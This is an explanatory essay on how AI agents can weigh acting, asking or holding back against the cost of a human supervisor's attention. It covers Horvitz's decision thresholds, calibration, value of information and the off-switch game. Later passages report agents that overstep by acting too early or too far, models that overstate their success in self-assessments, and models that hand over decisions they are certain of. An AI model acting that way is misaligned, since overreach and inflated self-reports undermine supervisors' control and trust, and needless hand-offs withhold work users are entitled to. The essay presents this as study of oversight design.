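# Minimising the cognitive cost to a human supervisor in AI-assisted workflows

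## Why a supervisor's attention counts as a cost

In AI-assisted work, a supervisor hands a task to a software system but remains responsible for the result. The supervisor directs the system, answers its questions and checks its work, all of which takes time they could have spent on something else. Cognitive cost is the attention, mental effort and lost time that an interaction requires of the supervisor. The practical problem is to decide how much cognitive cost a better result is worth.

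Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes the essay at length. Simon held that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. By his test, a new computer or department relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An AI system that does an hour's work and then sends its supervisor an hour's reading fails that test.

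### A clerk and a payments agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to other software, that carries out a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what it has found so far. This one opens an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, fills in the amount and the bank account, and sends the payment. A clerk supervises the agent but also has to phone suppliers and close the month's books.

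Most invoices match their records, but occasionally a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment, or an invoice bills for 120 boxes when the delivery record shows 100. The agent can then pay anyway, ask the clerk first, or leave the invoice unpaid. A process has a human in the loop if it cannot go past some point without a person's decision. The term doesn't specify how many such points there are, so it applies whether the clerk must approve every payment or only the unusual ones.

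Comparing these arrangements takes a common scale. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, here for the company, and for payments it is convenient to count it in pounds. Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. All the figures in the payments example are invented. Say that a correct payment is worth £20 to the company, a wrong one costs it £500, and an invoice left unpaid counts as zero. If a routine invoice has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the expected utility of paying it is

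0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 500 = £19.48.

If an invoice with new bank details has a 10% chance of being wrong, the sum becomes

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −£32.

The second payment would have gone through without trouble nine times out of ten, but leaving the invoice alone would still be better.

### What one question takes from the clerk

Suppose an AI agent tells a clerk that a supplier's account number has changed and asks whether to send the payment to the new account. Typing "yes" takes a second, but nearly all of the cognitive cost comes from deciding whether that is the right answer.

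Noticing the message can break the clerk's train of thought, even if the answer waits until later. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats this interruption as a separate cost in a mathematical model where several agents share one person, such as a procurement manager whose agents each handle a purchase. Submitting a question has one cost, for the interruption, and answering it has another, for the person's time. If an agent keeps searching old orders and finds the answer before the manager gets to the question, it withdraws the question and only the first cost applies. The model also includes a cost for every period in which a task stays unfinished. This delay is also a cost of asking, but it affects the work rather than the manager's attention. In the payments case it would be a late fee, which should be counted with the results of the work.

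After noticing the agent's message, the clerk has to read it and then rebuild the context. The agent has just gone through the invoice, the earlier payments and the supplier's emails, while the clerk was thinking about something else. The clerk can decide only after that, and a careful decision about a changed bank account may well involve a phone call to the supplier.

Then the clerk has to get back to the interrupted work. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) distinguish two lags. The interruption lag runs from the alert to the start of the interrupting task, and the resumption lag runs from the end of that task to the moment the person resumes the old one. They attribute the resumption lag to intentions fading from memory. In their model the strength of a memory is ln(*n*/√*T*), where *n* is the number of times the person has recalled it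 and *T* is its age, so an intention weakens for as long as the person attends to something else. In their experiment, eight people got eight seconds' warning before an interruption and nine got none. The warned group resumed the old task faster, although the unwarned group sped up with practice.

Office workers can take much longer to return to an interrupted task. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) reports on two weeks of computer logs from 27 people at one company. Email alerts led to diversions averaging nine and a half minutes. People who had switched to their email immediately then took another sixteen and a half minutes, on average, to bring the old task back to where they had left it. They also used the break to write other emails and look into other programs, and some of that was surely useful, so it would be wrong to count 26 lost minutes for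 every alert. The time taken to bring the old task back also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. Still, the logs make it doubtful that the time spent on the reply is a fair measure of how much an alert disrupts work.

The remaining item is the work the clerk would otherwise have done, which is easy to count twice. Noticing, reading, rebuilding context, deciding and returning all take minutes, and the value of those minutes comes from the work the clerk could have done in them. That value already accounts for the forgone work, so it should not be added as a separate item.

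### The objective, and two simpler ones

With results and attention on one scale, the aim for the clerk and the agent together is to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected utility of results − λ × attention used.

The price of attention, λ (lambda), is the utility given up for each extra minute of the supervisor's attention. Suppose λ is £1 per minute and a check takes the clerk four minutes in total. The cost of asking, *c*, is then £4. For simplicity, suppose also that the clerk catches and corrects every fault. Asking about the changed bank details is then worth £20 − £4 = £16. Leaving the invoice is worth £0, and paying it without asking is worth −£32.

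*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective of the same form to evaluate AI agents in customer service. It measures attention in units instead of minutes. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for example because the customer had already given the answer. Across eight language models, agents that could ask freely asked a simulated customer an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three questions cut the attention used by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward they earned without a limit. Many of the questions therefore added little reward, but the limit did reduce it, and whether the saving justifies the loss depends on λ. The customers were simulated and another language model scored the questions, so the percentages may not hold for a real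 clerk. The measure has some support from human judgements. When people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with it 75% of the time about which had taken more effort.

Two simpler aims are common, but each leaves out half of the objective. One is to get the best results and treat attention as free, and the other is to involve people as little as possible. Both can be applied to a day with 100 invoices, of which 95 are routine and five have changed bank details, using the same invented figures as before.

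| Arrangement | Expected results | Clerk's time | Results minus attention, at £1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk checks all 100 | £2,000.00 | 400 minutes | £1,600.00 |
| Clerk checks the five odd ones, agent pays the rest | £1,950.60 | 20 minutes | £1,930.60 |
| Agent pays the 95 and leaves five unpaid | £1,850.60 | none | £1,850.60 |
| Agent pays all 100 | £1,690.60 | none | £1,690.60 |

If attention is free, the first row is the best choice because it has the best results. But compared with the second row, it takes 380 more minutes of the clerk's day and brings in £49.40, or 13 pence a minute. If the clerk's time is worth £1 a minute, the company would do better to let the agent pay everything unchecked. Aiming only for the best results also sets no limit on how many questions the agent should ask, since any question with the slightest chance of improving a payment is worth asking.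 And the first row assumes that the clerk catches every fault, but people who face a long run of approval requests tend to look at each one less closely.

The last two rows both take zero minutes of the clerk's time, so aiming only to minimise that time gives no reason to prefer either. But one sends money to five doubtful accounts, and the other, which leaves five suppliers waiting, comes out £160 better. Spending 20 minutes is better than both. It comes out £100 ahead of leaving the five invoices unpaid (£5 a minute) and £260 ahead of paying them without checking (£13 a minute).

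A rough estimate of λ is enough in this example. Checking the five odd invoices is the best of the four arrangements as long as a minute of the clerk's attention is worth between 13 pence and £5, or roughly £8 to £300 an hour. Because λ differs between users and isn't known in advance, Zhang and colleagues report the value of λ at which two policies break even. The assumption that the agent can tell which five invoices are odd is harder to justify, and the arrangement in the second row is impossible without it.

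### Agents or direct manipulation

Researchers in human–computer interaction argued about how much people should leave to software long before language models. In the 1990s Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab promoted interface agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and use them to act without waiting for a command. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favoured direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing at them, see the effect immediately and can reverse it.

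Maes's case was largely about attention. In a 1994 article, excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Maes objected that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and "monitor all events". Maes and Shneiderman debated in public in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Maes argued there that people with too much to do delegate to assistants and students, and would have to delegate to software too. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing its engine, Maes would want someone else to do the repair.

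Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. In his view, people can answer for what a system does only if they understand it and can predict it. When asked about cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, sometimes when it could have helped. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) includes his statement for one of the debates alongside Maes's. In it, he doubted that a computer could easily work out what a user intends. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics.

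Maes and Shneiderman were closer than they were billed to be. Maes called the two approaches complementary, and Shneiderman granted that adaptive software could be useful beneath an interface that stayed predictable. Part of their remaining difference came from the stakes involved. Maes had chosen applications where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. A payments agent has the repetitive workload that makes delegation attractive, but somebody has to answer for its mistakes.

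In 1999 Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two approaches in mixed-initiative systems, where either the person or the machine may take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program at Microsoft that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in, whichever had the highest expected utility. Horvitz counted "potentially bothering a user needlessly" among the costs, and noted that an unwanted action does more harm the more deeply the user is absorbed in something else. He included this harm in the utilities of the outcomes. A separate term with λ expresses the same idea and makes the cost of attention explicit.

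LookOut dealt with one person reading one email. By late 2026, a single supervisor may have several agents running at once, each for long stretches. Wang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. They also cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort through their agents' competing requests. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that one person cannot review every decision a fleet of agents makes. But as *JarvisBench* (2026) points out, an agent that gets no timely attention can go far in the wrong direction before anyone notices.

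## Acting, asking or holding back

A supervisor running several agents can't tell each one when to go ahead and when to check in every case, so the agents need a rule. Under the rule in Horvitz's 1999 paper, the system uses the probability that the person wants something done and a value for each possible outcome to pick the option with the highest expected utility. In practice, the system compares the probability with one or two fixed thresholds, which takes little enough computation to do for every email or invoice.

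### The threshold for acting

Suppose a user opens an email, and a program could respond by opening the calendar to arrange a meeting. The probability that the user has this goal (G), given the evidence (E, here the words of the email), is p(G|E). The program can act (A), start a dialogue by asking the user (D) or not act (¬A), and the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), so there are six outcomes to value. Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from zero to one. The values below are invented.

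| Outcome | Utility | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts and the user wanted it to | u(A,G) | 1 |
| The program acts and the user didn't want it to | u(A,¬G) | 0 |
| The program does nothing and the user wanted help | u(¬A,G) | 0.3 |
| The program does nothing and the user wanted nothing | u(¬A,¬G) | 0.9 |
| The program asks and the user wanted help | u(D,G) | 0.85 |
| The program asks and the user wanted nothing | u(D,¬G) | 0.7 |

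Failing to open the calendar when the user wants it scores 0.3 because the user can still open it by hand. An unwanted calendar is worse because it covers whatever the user was reading.

Leave asking aside for the moment and write p for p(G|E). The expected utilities of the other two options are

acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

holding back: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G).

They are equal when

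p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)].

The left side is what acting gains if the user wants it, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is what acting loses if the user doesn't. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}.

With the example values, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625. The program should act above that probability and do nothing below it.

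The formula uses only differences between utilities, so they can be measured in pounds instead of on a scale from zero to one. In the invented payments example, a correct payment was worth £20, a wrong one cost £500 and an unpaid invoice counted as zero. The threshold for paying without a check is therefore 500/520, or about 96%. The invoice with new bank details, at 90%, is below that threshold.

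The threshold also depends on circumstances. In Horvitz's example, a user in a hurry loses more when the system doesn't help. If that lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.5. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar may cover nothing important. If that raises u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.42.

### The range in which to ask

Asking has an expected utility of 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p). Compared with doing the right thing without asking, it lowers utility by 0.15 if the user wants help (from 1 to 0.85) and by 0.2 if not (from 0.9 to 0.7). These two differences are the cost of asking, *c*, assuming the answer shows whether the user wants help.

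| Probability of the goal | Holding back | Asking | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.84** | 0.715 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.775** | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.835 | **0.9** |

There are now two thresholds, and the same algebra gives both. Asking becomes better than holding back at

[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]} = 0.2 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27,

and acting becomes better than asking at

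[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]} = 0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82.

So the program should ask whenever the probability lies between about 0.27 and 0.82. If the user is concentrating and this lowers the score for asking by 0.2, the range shrinks to about 0.53–0.59. Asking has its greatest advantage at the old threshold of 0.5625, where it scores 0.78 and the other two options score 0.56. If interrupting the user lowers the score for asking by more than about 0.22, the program should never ask.

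A user who is concentrating will probably mind an unwanted calendar more. If that outcome also gets worse by 0.2, the program should ask when the probability that the user wants the calendar is between 0.53 and 0.67. Concentration is therefore a reason for the program both to ask less often and to act less often without asking.

Sometimes one option is never best. In the payments example, a check costs £4 and the clerk corrects any fault, so asking is always worth £16 and is better than leaving the invoice unpaid. The agent therefore only has to choose between paying and asking. A wrong payment is £520 worse than a correct one, so the agent should pay without asking only if the invoice has at least a 1 − 4/520 = 99.2% chance of being right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves more generally that when the only choice is between acting and handing over to a person, the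 best threshold for the chance of being right is one minus the ratio of the cost of handing over to the cost of an error.

### LookOut

LookOut, the scheduling assistant in Horvitz's paper, was an add-on for the Outlook email program. It estimated probabilities with a linear support vector machine, a text classifier that learns from examples how to weigh a text's features to separate two categories. The classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to the calendar and 500 not.

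LookOut then compared the probability with its two thresholds. If the probability was above the upper threshold, LookOut searched the message for a date and time without asking, and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it was between the thresholds, LookOut asked first, either in an ordinary dialogue box or through an animated character that spoke and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If it was below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still call it by clicking an icon. If the user didn't answer a question, the character waited for a time that depended on the probability that the user wanted the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A separate timing model set how long LookOut gave the user to read before offering anything.

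Users could enter their own utilities, from which LookOut calculated the two thresholds, or set the thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier, but it still implies a judgment about how bad an unwanted action is compared with a missed one. If a program cannot ask, a user who tells it to act only when the probability that the action is wanted exceeds 0.9 is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed one, because 0.9/0.1 = 9.

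When the second stage couldn't find a definite day and time, LookOut showed the user a suitable stretch of the calendar, such as the whole week. This left the user near the right place without creating a made-up appointment they would have to undo.

LookOut never shipped as a product, according to Mutlu's university lecture on interaction design, *AI as Design Material*. Horvitz's paper gives no accuracy figure for the classifier and doesn't compare LookOut with a simpler design. Horvitz makes a good case that the rule is coherent, but evidence of how well such a rule works in practice has to come from later systems.

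### Twelve principles and what they save

The expected-utility rule is one of the paper's twelve principles for mixed-initiative systems. Mutlu's lecture sorts them by the question a designer should ask: whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system knows enough, whether the timing is right, and whether the user stays in control. They can also be sorted by what they save the user, keeping the paper's numbering.

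| What the user is spared | Principles |
|---|---|
| Doing the work by hand | Automate where this adds real value (1) |
| Actions nobody wanted | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals (2); weigh costs and benefits before acting (4) |
| Needless or badly timed interruptions | Take the user's attention into account (3); ask in order to settle key uncertainties (5); follow social courtesies (10) |
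| Cleaning up after a wrong guess | Make the service easy to start and stop (6); limit the cost of poor guesses (7); do less when unsure (8); let the user refine the result (9) |
| Saying the same thing twice | Remember recent interactions (11); keep learning from the user (12) |

The principles about wrong guesses also save the supervisor's attention by reducing the number of questions. Suppose a single keystroke dismisses an unwanted calendar, and this raises u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.4. The threshold between asking and acting then falls from 0.82 to 0.67, so the program asks less often even though it has no more information about the user. A reliable undo should have the same effect for an AI agent that writes code or moves files.

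### Calibration

A probability estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted thing happens. For example, the user wants the calendar for 80% of the emails to which a calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 0.8. The thresholds give the best decisions only if the probabilities are calibrated or nearly so.

LookOut's training set could have led it to act when it should have asked. Half of the training messages were about scheduling, but in an ordinary inbox the share might be one in ten. If so, an email that the classifier puts at 0.9 has only about a 0.5 probability of being about scheduling. Horvitz describes no correction for this, but LookOut continued to store messages from the user's own mail and could retrain on them, which would have reduced the error over time.

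An error in an estimated probability changes the decision only if a threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. In the example, a program that estimates 0.7 when the true value is 0.5 still asks, which is still the right decision. This may be why rough estimates were good enough in an experiment by Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*. In a simulated coding task where they knew the true probabilities, they asked a language model to estimate them and then calculated the best decisions from its estimates. Those decisions were as good as ones based on the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices.

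Often, though, the errors are too large to ignore. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then had the same models review the results and estimate the chance of success. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Suppose a program made the first of these errors about a user's goal, with the utilities of the example. If it couldn't ask, it would act, for an expected utility of 0.35, when holding back would have given 0.69. If it could ask, it would do so at either probability, so the error would make no difference. A wide range for asking thus gives some protection against overconfidence, but it also leads to more questions. When the user is busy, the range narrows and gives less protection.

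One remedy is to adjust a model's estimates to fit its past results. Using a standard method, Kaddour and colleagues cut the average gap between one model's stated confidence and its success rate from 42 percentage points to one. But calibrated estimates can still be useless. If 35% of tasks succeed, an estimate of 35% for every task is perfectly calibrated, but the rule then makes the same choice each time. That model's adjusted estimates were only slightly better than this. A successful task had a higher estimate than a failed one in 58% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

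Asking an agent to report its uncertainty may also distract it from the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success was 28.6% for the method with the least uncertainty reporting and 27.0% for the one with the most.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor calibration affects a rule like Horvitz's. It describes an assistant that offers unrequested help, using a threshold derived from the costs of false alarms and missed help, much as in the 1999 paper. With uncalibrated probabilities, a threshold based on fixed costs missed 61% of the cases that called for help, and 40% of its offers were false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 missed 8%, with 28% false alarms. After further training, the cost-based version did better than the 0.5 threshold, and recalibrating its probabilities cut false alarms from 25.2% to 22.9%. A designer who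 can't check an agent's calibration therefore seems better off with a crude threshold that works on past cases than with a precise one derived from costs.

### Costs and permissions

The rule also depends on knowing the utilities. Estimating them is a separate problem, but even when they are known, telling a language model about them isn't enough to make it act on them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and told each model how accurate its predictions were likely to be. They then looked for the accuracy at which the model was as likely to hand the decision to a person as to act. This was about 53% for one model and above 100% for two others, which means those two would mostly have handed over even predictions that were certain to be right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

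The researchers also told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as handing over, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length before choosing. After training on worked calculations, it made essentially no mistakes when it was told the accuracy, and was right about 84% of the time when it had to estimate the accuracy itself. The calculation is therefore easy to teach, but estimating the probability remains difficult.

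An alternative is to do the calculation outside the model. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for robots that take spoken or written instructions. One part of the system estimates probabilities, and a separate table records how serious each kind of error is. An operator who decides that an accident is worse than previously thought only has to change the table. On household instructions, the average loss per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 when a model was given the same table and made the decision directly. The advantage was smaller in unfamiliar settings and mostly not statistically significant there. The method also needs eleven model outputs per decision instead of one.

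Some limits on an agent should hold however large the benefit of crossing them. Under expected utility alone, a large enough benefit can justify any action. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, therefore treats authorisation as a hard limit. The agent first removes every action it has no permission for, then compares the expected utilities of the rest. It can still ask for permission. For example, a payments agent allowed to spend up to £5,000 must ask before paying a £6,000 invoice, however confident it is in the invoice.

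### More than one goal

LookOut estimated only the probability that the user wanted the calendar, but a general-purpose agent faces more possibilities. Derner's robots classify instructions as clear, ambiguous, infeasible (because the robot lacks an object or ability) or unsafe. The table of losses below states the operator's preferences.

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
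| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot still picks the option with the lowest expected loss, but it can no longer use a single threshold to decide when to act. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be infeasible, the robot should carry it out. If the 10% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the robot should ask, because when an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act only if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 95%.

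Calibration is more demanding when some possibilities are rare but harmful. One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. Ten identical answers don't prove certainty, so the method leaves a little probability for the answers that never came up. For Claude Haiku 5.5 without a reasoning step, ten votes out of ten for "clear" gave an 86% chance of "clear" and just under 5% for each of the other answers. The small chance that the instruction was unsafe, together with the other probabilities, was enough to make asking the better option. With this method, two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested never carried out a clear instruction without asking first. Adding the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed the problem. The improved version carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the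 tests, but it carried out fewer of the clear household instructions than a model that chose for itself (72% against 92%).

People often accept a suggestion that came at a bad moment, so Fu and colleagues estimate the probability that a user wants help separately from the probability that they would accept it. When their system used only the probability of acceptance, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms.

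A more basic objection is that the agent may be considering the wrong possibilities. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that mixed-initiative systems take the goals and the relevant factors as given, so an agent's confidence can be well calibrated within an incomplete picture of the task. For example, a payments agent could be rightly 99.9% sure of an invoice's amount and bank details, but unaware that the company cancelled the contract last week because nobody told it that contracts matter. No threshold helps, because the agent has no probability for a possibility it doesn't consider. Kaur and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, and they grant that some systems help people discover goals they hadn't put into words. LookOut could ask only a yes-or-no question, but a language-model agent can ask an open one, and the reply may mention the contract.

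### More than one step

The simplest form of the rule assumes a single decision with immediate consequences. But an agent that does nothing now can act later, when it has more information, so Tang and colleagues include the value of waiting in the value of staying silent. If waiting does little harm and more evidence is coming, an agent may do better to stay silent, even when acting or asking would be the best choice if it could decide only once.

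In the model by Wang and colleagues, the threshold is instead a number of failed searches. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it again or ask a person, and the best policy is to ask once it reaches that number. In one of their examples, the agent should ask at once if submitting a question costs 1.5 or less in the model's units, after one failure if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

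Calibration at each step doesn't carry over to a whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If errors always occur in the same few runs, it is 95%, and if no two ever occur in the same run, it is 50%. The supervisor can't tell from the step probabilities alone which of these applies. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors within a run were related. They also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number, and that averaging over whole runs could hide overconfidence that appeared late.

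It is possible to measure the longer-term value of each option, at least in a simulation. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had a choice. From each point they made the agent try every permitted kind of action for one turn, and then let it finish the task in its usual way. This produced 3,115 outcomes, which they scored as

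success − λ × interaction cost − η × unauthorised irreversible errors,

where λ and η are weights that express how much each cost matters. They then trained a small model to predict the scores and choose the agent's next kind of action. With the smallest agent, this improved the overall test score by up to 0.0575. The scores describe what happens after one intervention, however, and repeated interventions change what comes next. The researchers got the most reliable results when the small model handed back control after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row.

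### Open-ended actions

LookOut offered only one service, but a language-model agent can write any message or run any command, so nobody can list a utility for each action in advance. Recent work deals with this by sorting actions into a few kinds. Liu and colleagues use four: asking, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) has a programming assistant choose between notifying the developer, asking a question, preparing a draft and staying silent. The paper subtracts the cost of interruption from the expected utility of each option, as the objective with λ does.

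Tang and colleagues show how the thresholds generalise. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best option changes only where two lines cross, and an option whose line is never the highest can be ignored. In the invented example, suppose the program can also draft an appointment without saving it, with a utility of 0.9 if the user wants one and 0.6 if not. It should then ask when p is between 0.27 and 0.67, draft the appointment between 0.67 and 0.86, and save it unprompted only above 0.86, so drafting replaces some of the questions and some of the riskier actions.

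The weakness is that each utility line applies only to a particular action. A careless draft and a good one have different utilities even when someone is equally likely to want a draft. So the agent has to judge the quality of what it is about to do as well as the chance that someone wants it.

Current agents tend to do too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge 8,000 responses by ten models to simulated everyday situations, such as a calendar entry for a trip that calls for supplies. The models could observe, alert the user, prepare something or carry out an action. The best model's responses were acceptable 73% of the time. Of the responses the judges rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent in fewer than 1% of cases and never when the user needed help, but only 55% of its responses were acceptable. The two best models stayed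 silent about 30% of the time. Only one person, who was not the affected user, judged each response, so the figures can't show how much individual users would differ. But they suggest that giving an agent the option to hold back has little effect if its threshold for acting is too low.

Horvitz's approach carries over best where the possible moves can be listed. Vatsa and Eiers studied simulated customer support for mobile phones, where an agent's messages vary endlessly but it chooses from a short list of actions, such as running a check, fixing a fault or handing the customer to a person. They estimated the probabilities from past conversations, calculated the best move for each situation in advance, and used the language model only for the rest. This raised the share of cases an open-weight model solved from 29% to 96%, with 93% fewer calls to the model. The same method did little for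 an agent that fixes bugs in a software library, where most of the work is writing the code. A threshold can still determine whether such an agent should ask before it submits a fix, but not what the fix should be.

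## How much a question to the supervisor is worth

In the calendar example, asking had a utility of 0.85 if the user wanted help and 0.7 if not. Each figure combines how much the answer improves the program's decision with the mental effort of giving it. An agent that estimates these two quantities separately can compare questions and take account of a supervisor who is unsure, busy or away.

### The value of an answer

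An answer is useful to an agent only if it could change what the agent does. Value of information measures this. It is the expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best option before it. The idea comes from the decision theory of the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. For a question q,

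VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b).

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, and V(b) is the expected utility of the best action under them. Each possible answer y has probability p(y) and would change the beliefs to b_y. The agent should ask question q only if VoI(q), the value of the information it would provide, is greater than c, the cost of asking.

When the probability that the user wants the calendar opened is 0.5625, the calendar program has an expected utility of 0.5625 whether it opens the calendar or does nothing. With a perfect answer from the user, it would open the calendar if the user wanted it (utility 1) and otherwise do nothing (utility 0.9). Its expected utility would then be 0.5625 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0.9 = 0.956, so the answer is worth the difference, 0.394.

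Suppose the user misreads the question and gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Following the answer has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if the user wants the calendar, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 if they don't. The average utility falls to 0.878, and the value of the answer falls to 0.315.

The earlier utilities for asking equal the utility of a perfect answer minus a cost of 0.15 or 0.20. The range in which the program should ask, 0.27 to 0.82, is therefore the range in which a perfect answer is worth more than its cost.

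| Probability that the user wants the calendar | Value of a perfect answer | Value if one answer in ten is wrong | Average cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.270 | 0.175 |
| 0.5625 | 0.394 | 0.315 | 0.172 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.155 |

The less reliable answer is worth nothing when the probability is below 0.125 or above about 0.92, because the program would then do the same thing whatever the user replied. If the program's estimate of the answers' reliability is correct, the value of information can't be negative before subtracting the burden of asking, since the program can always ignore an answer.

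A supervisor can sometimes fix a problem as well as identify it, which makes a question worth more. In the invented payments example, an invoice with new bank details had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the clerk could only confirm or reject the details, the agent would make the £20 payment nine times out of ten and otherwise leave the invoice unpaid, for an average value of £18. Because the clerk can also correct the details, the average rises by £2 to £20.

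The supervisor may also be unable to answer. In *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, Fleming and Cohen (2001) make the decision to ask depend on whether the user has the knowledge, is willing to share it and would understand the question. If there is a 60% chance that the clerk can settle the bank details, the question is worth £12 instead of £20, but it still takes £4 worth of the clerk's attention. In Fleming's slides on *The use of increasingly specific user models*, the estimate of what a particular user can answer becomes more specific as the system collects more information about that user.

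### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in research on whether a machine would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure of U, the utility of its planned action to that human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (utility 0), or defer to the human by proposing the action and waiting for them to allow it or press the off switch.

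A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot can get only the better of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of asking is never negative. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an instance of the theorem that information never has negative expected value, since the human's choice reveals whether U is above or below zero.

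Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected utility of 9 − 5 = 4. If the human stops the action whenever it is harmful, the expected utility is 9, so deferring gains 5. The original game doesn't subtract anything for the human's attention. If asking reduces utility by *c*, the robot should defer only if *c* is below 5.

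The gain from asking depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 4, the gain is about 0.02 when the standard deviation is 2 and about 1.6 when it is 8. When *c* is 1, only the more uncertain robot should ask.

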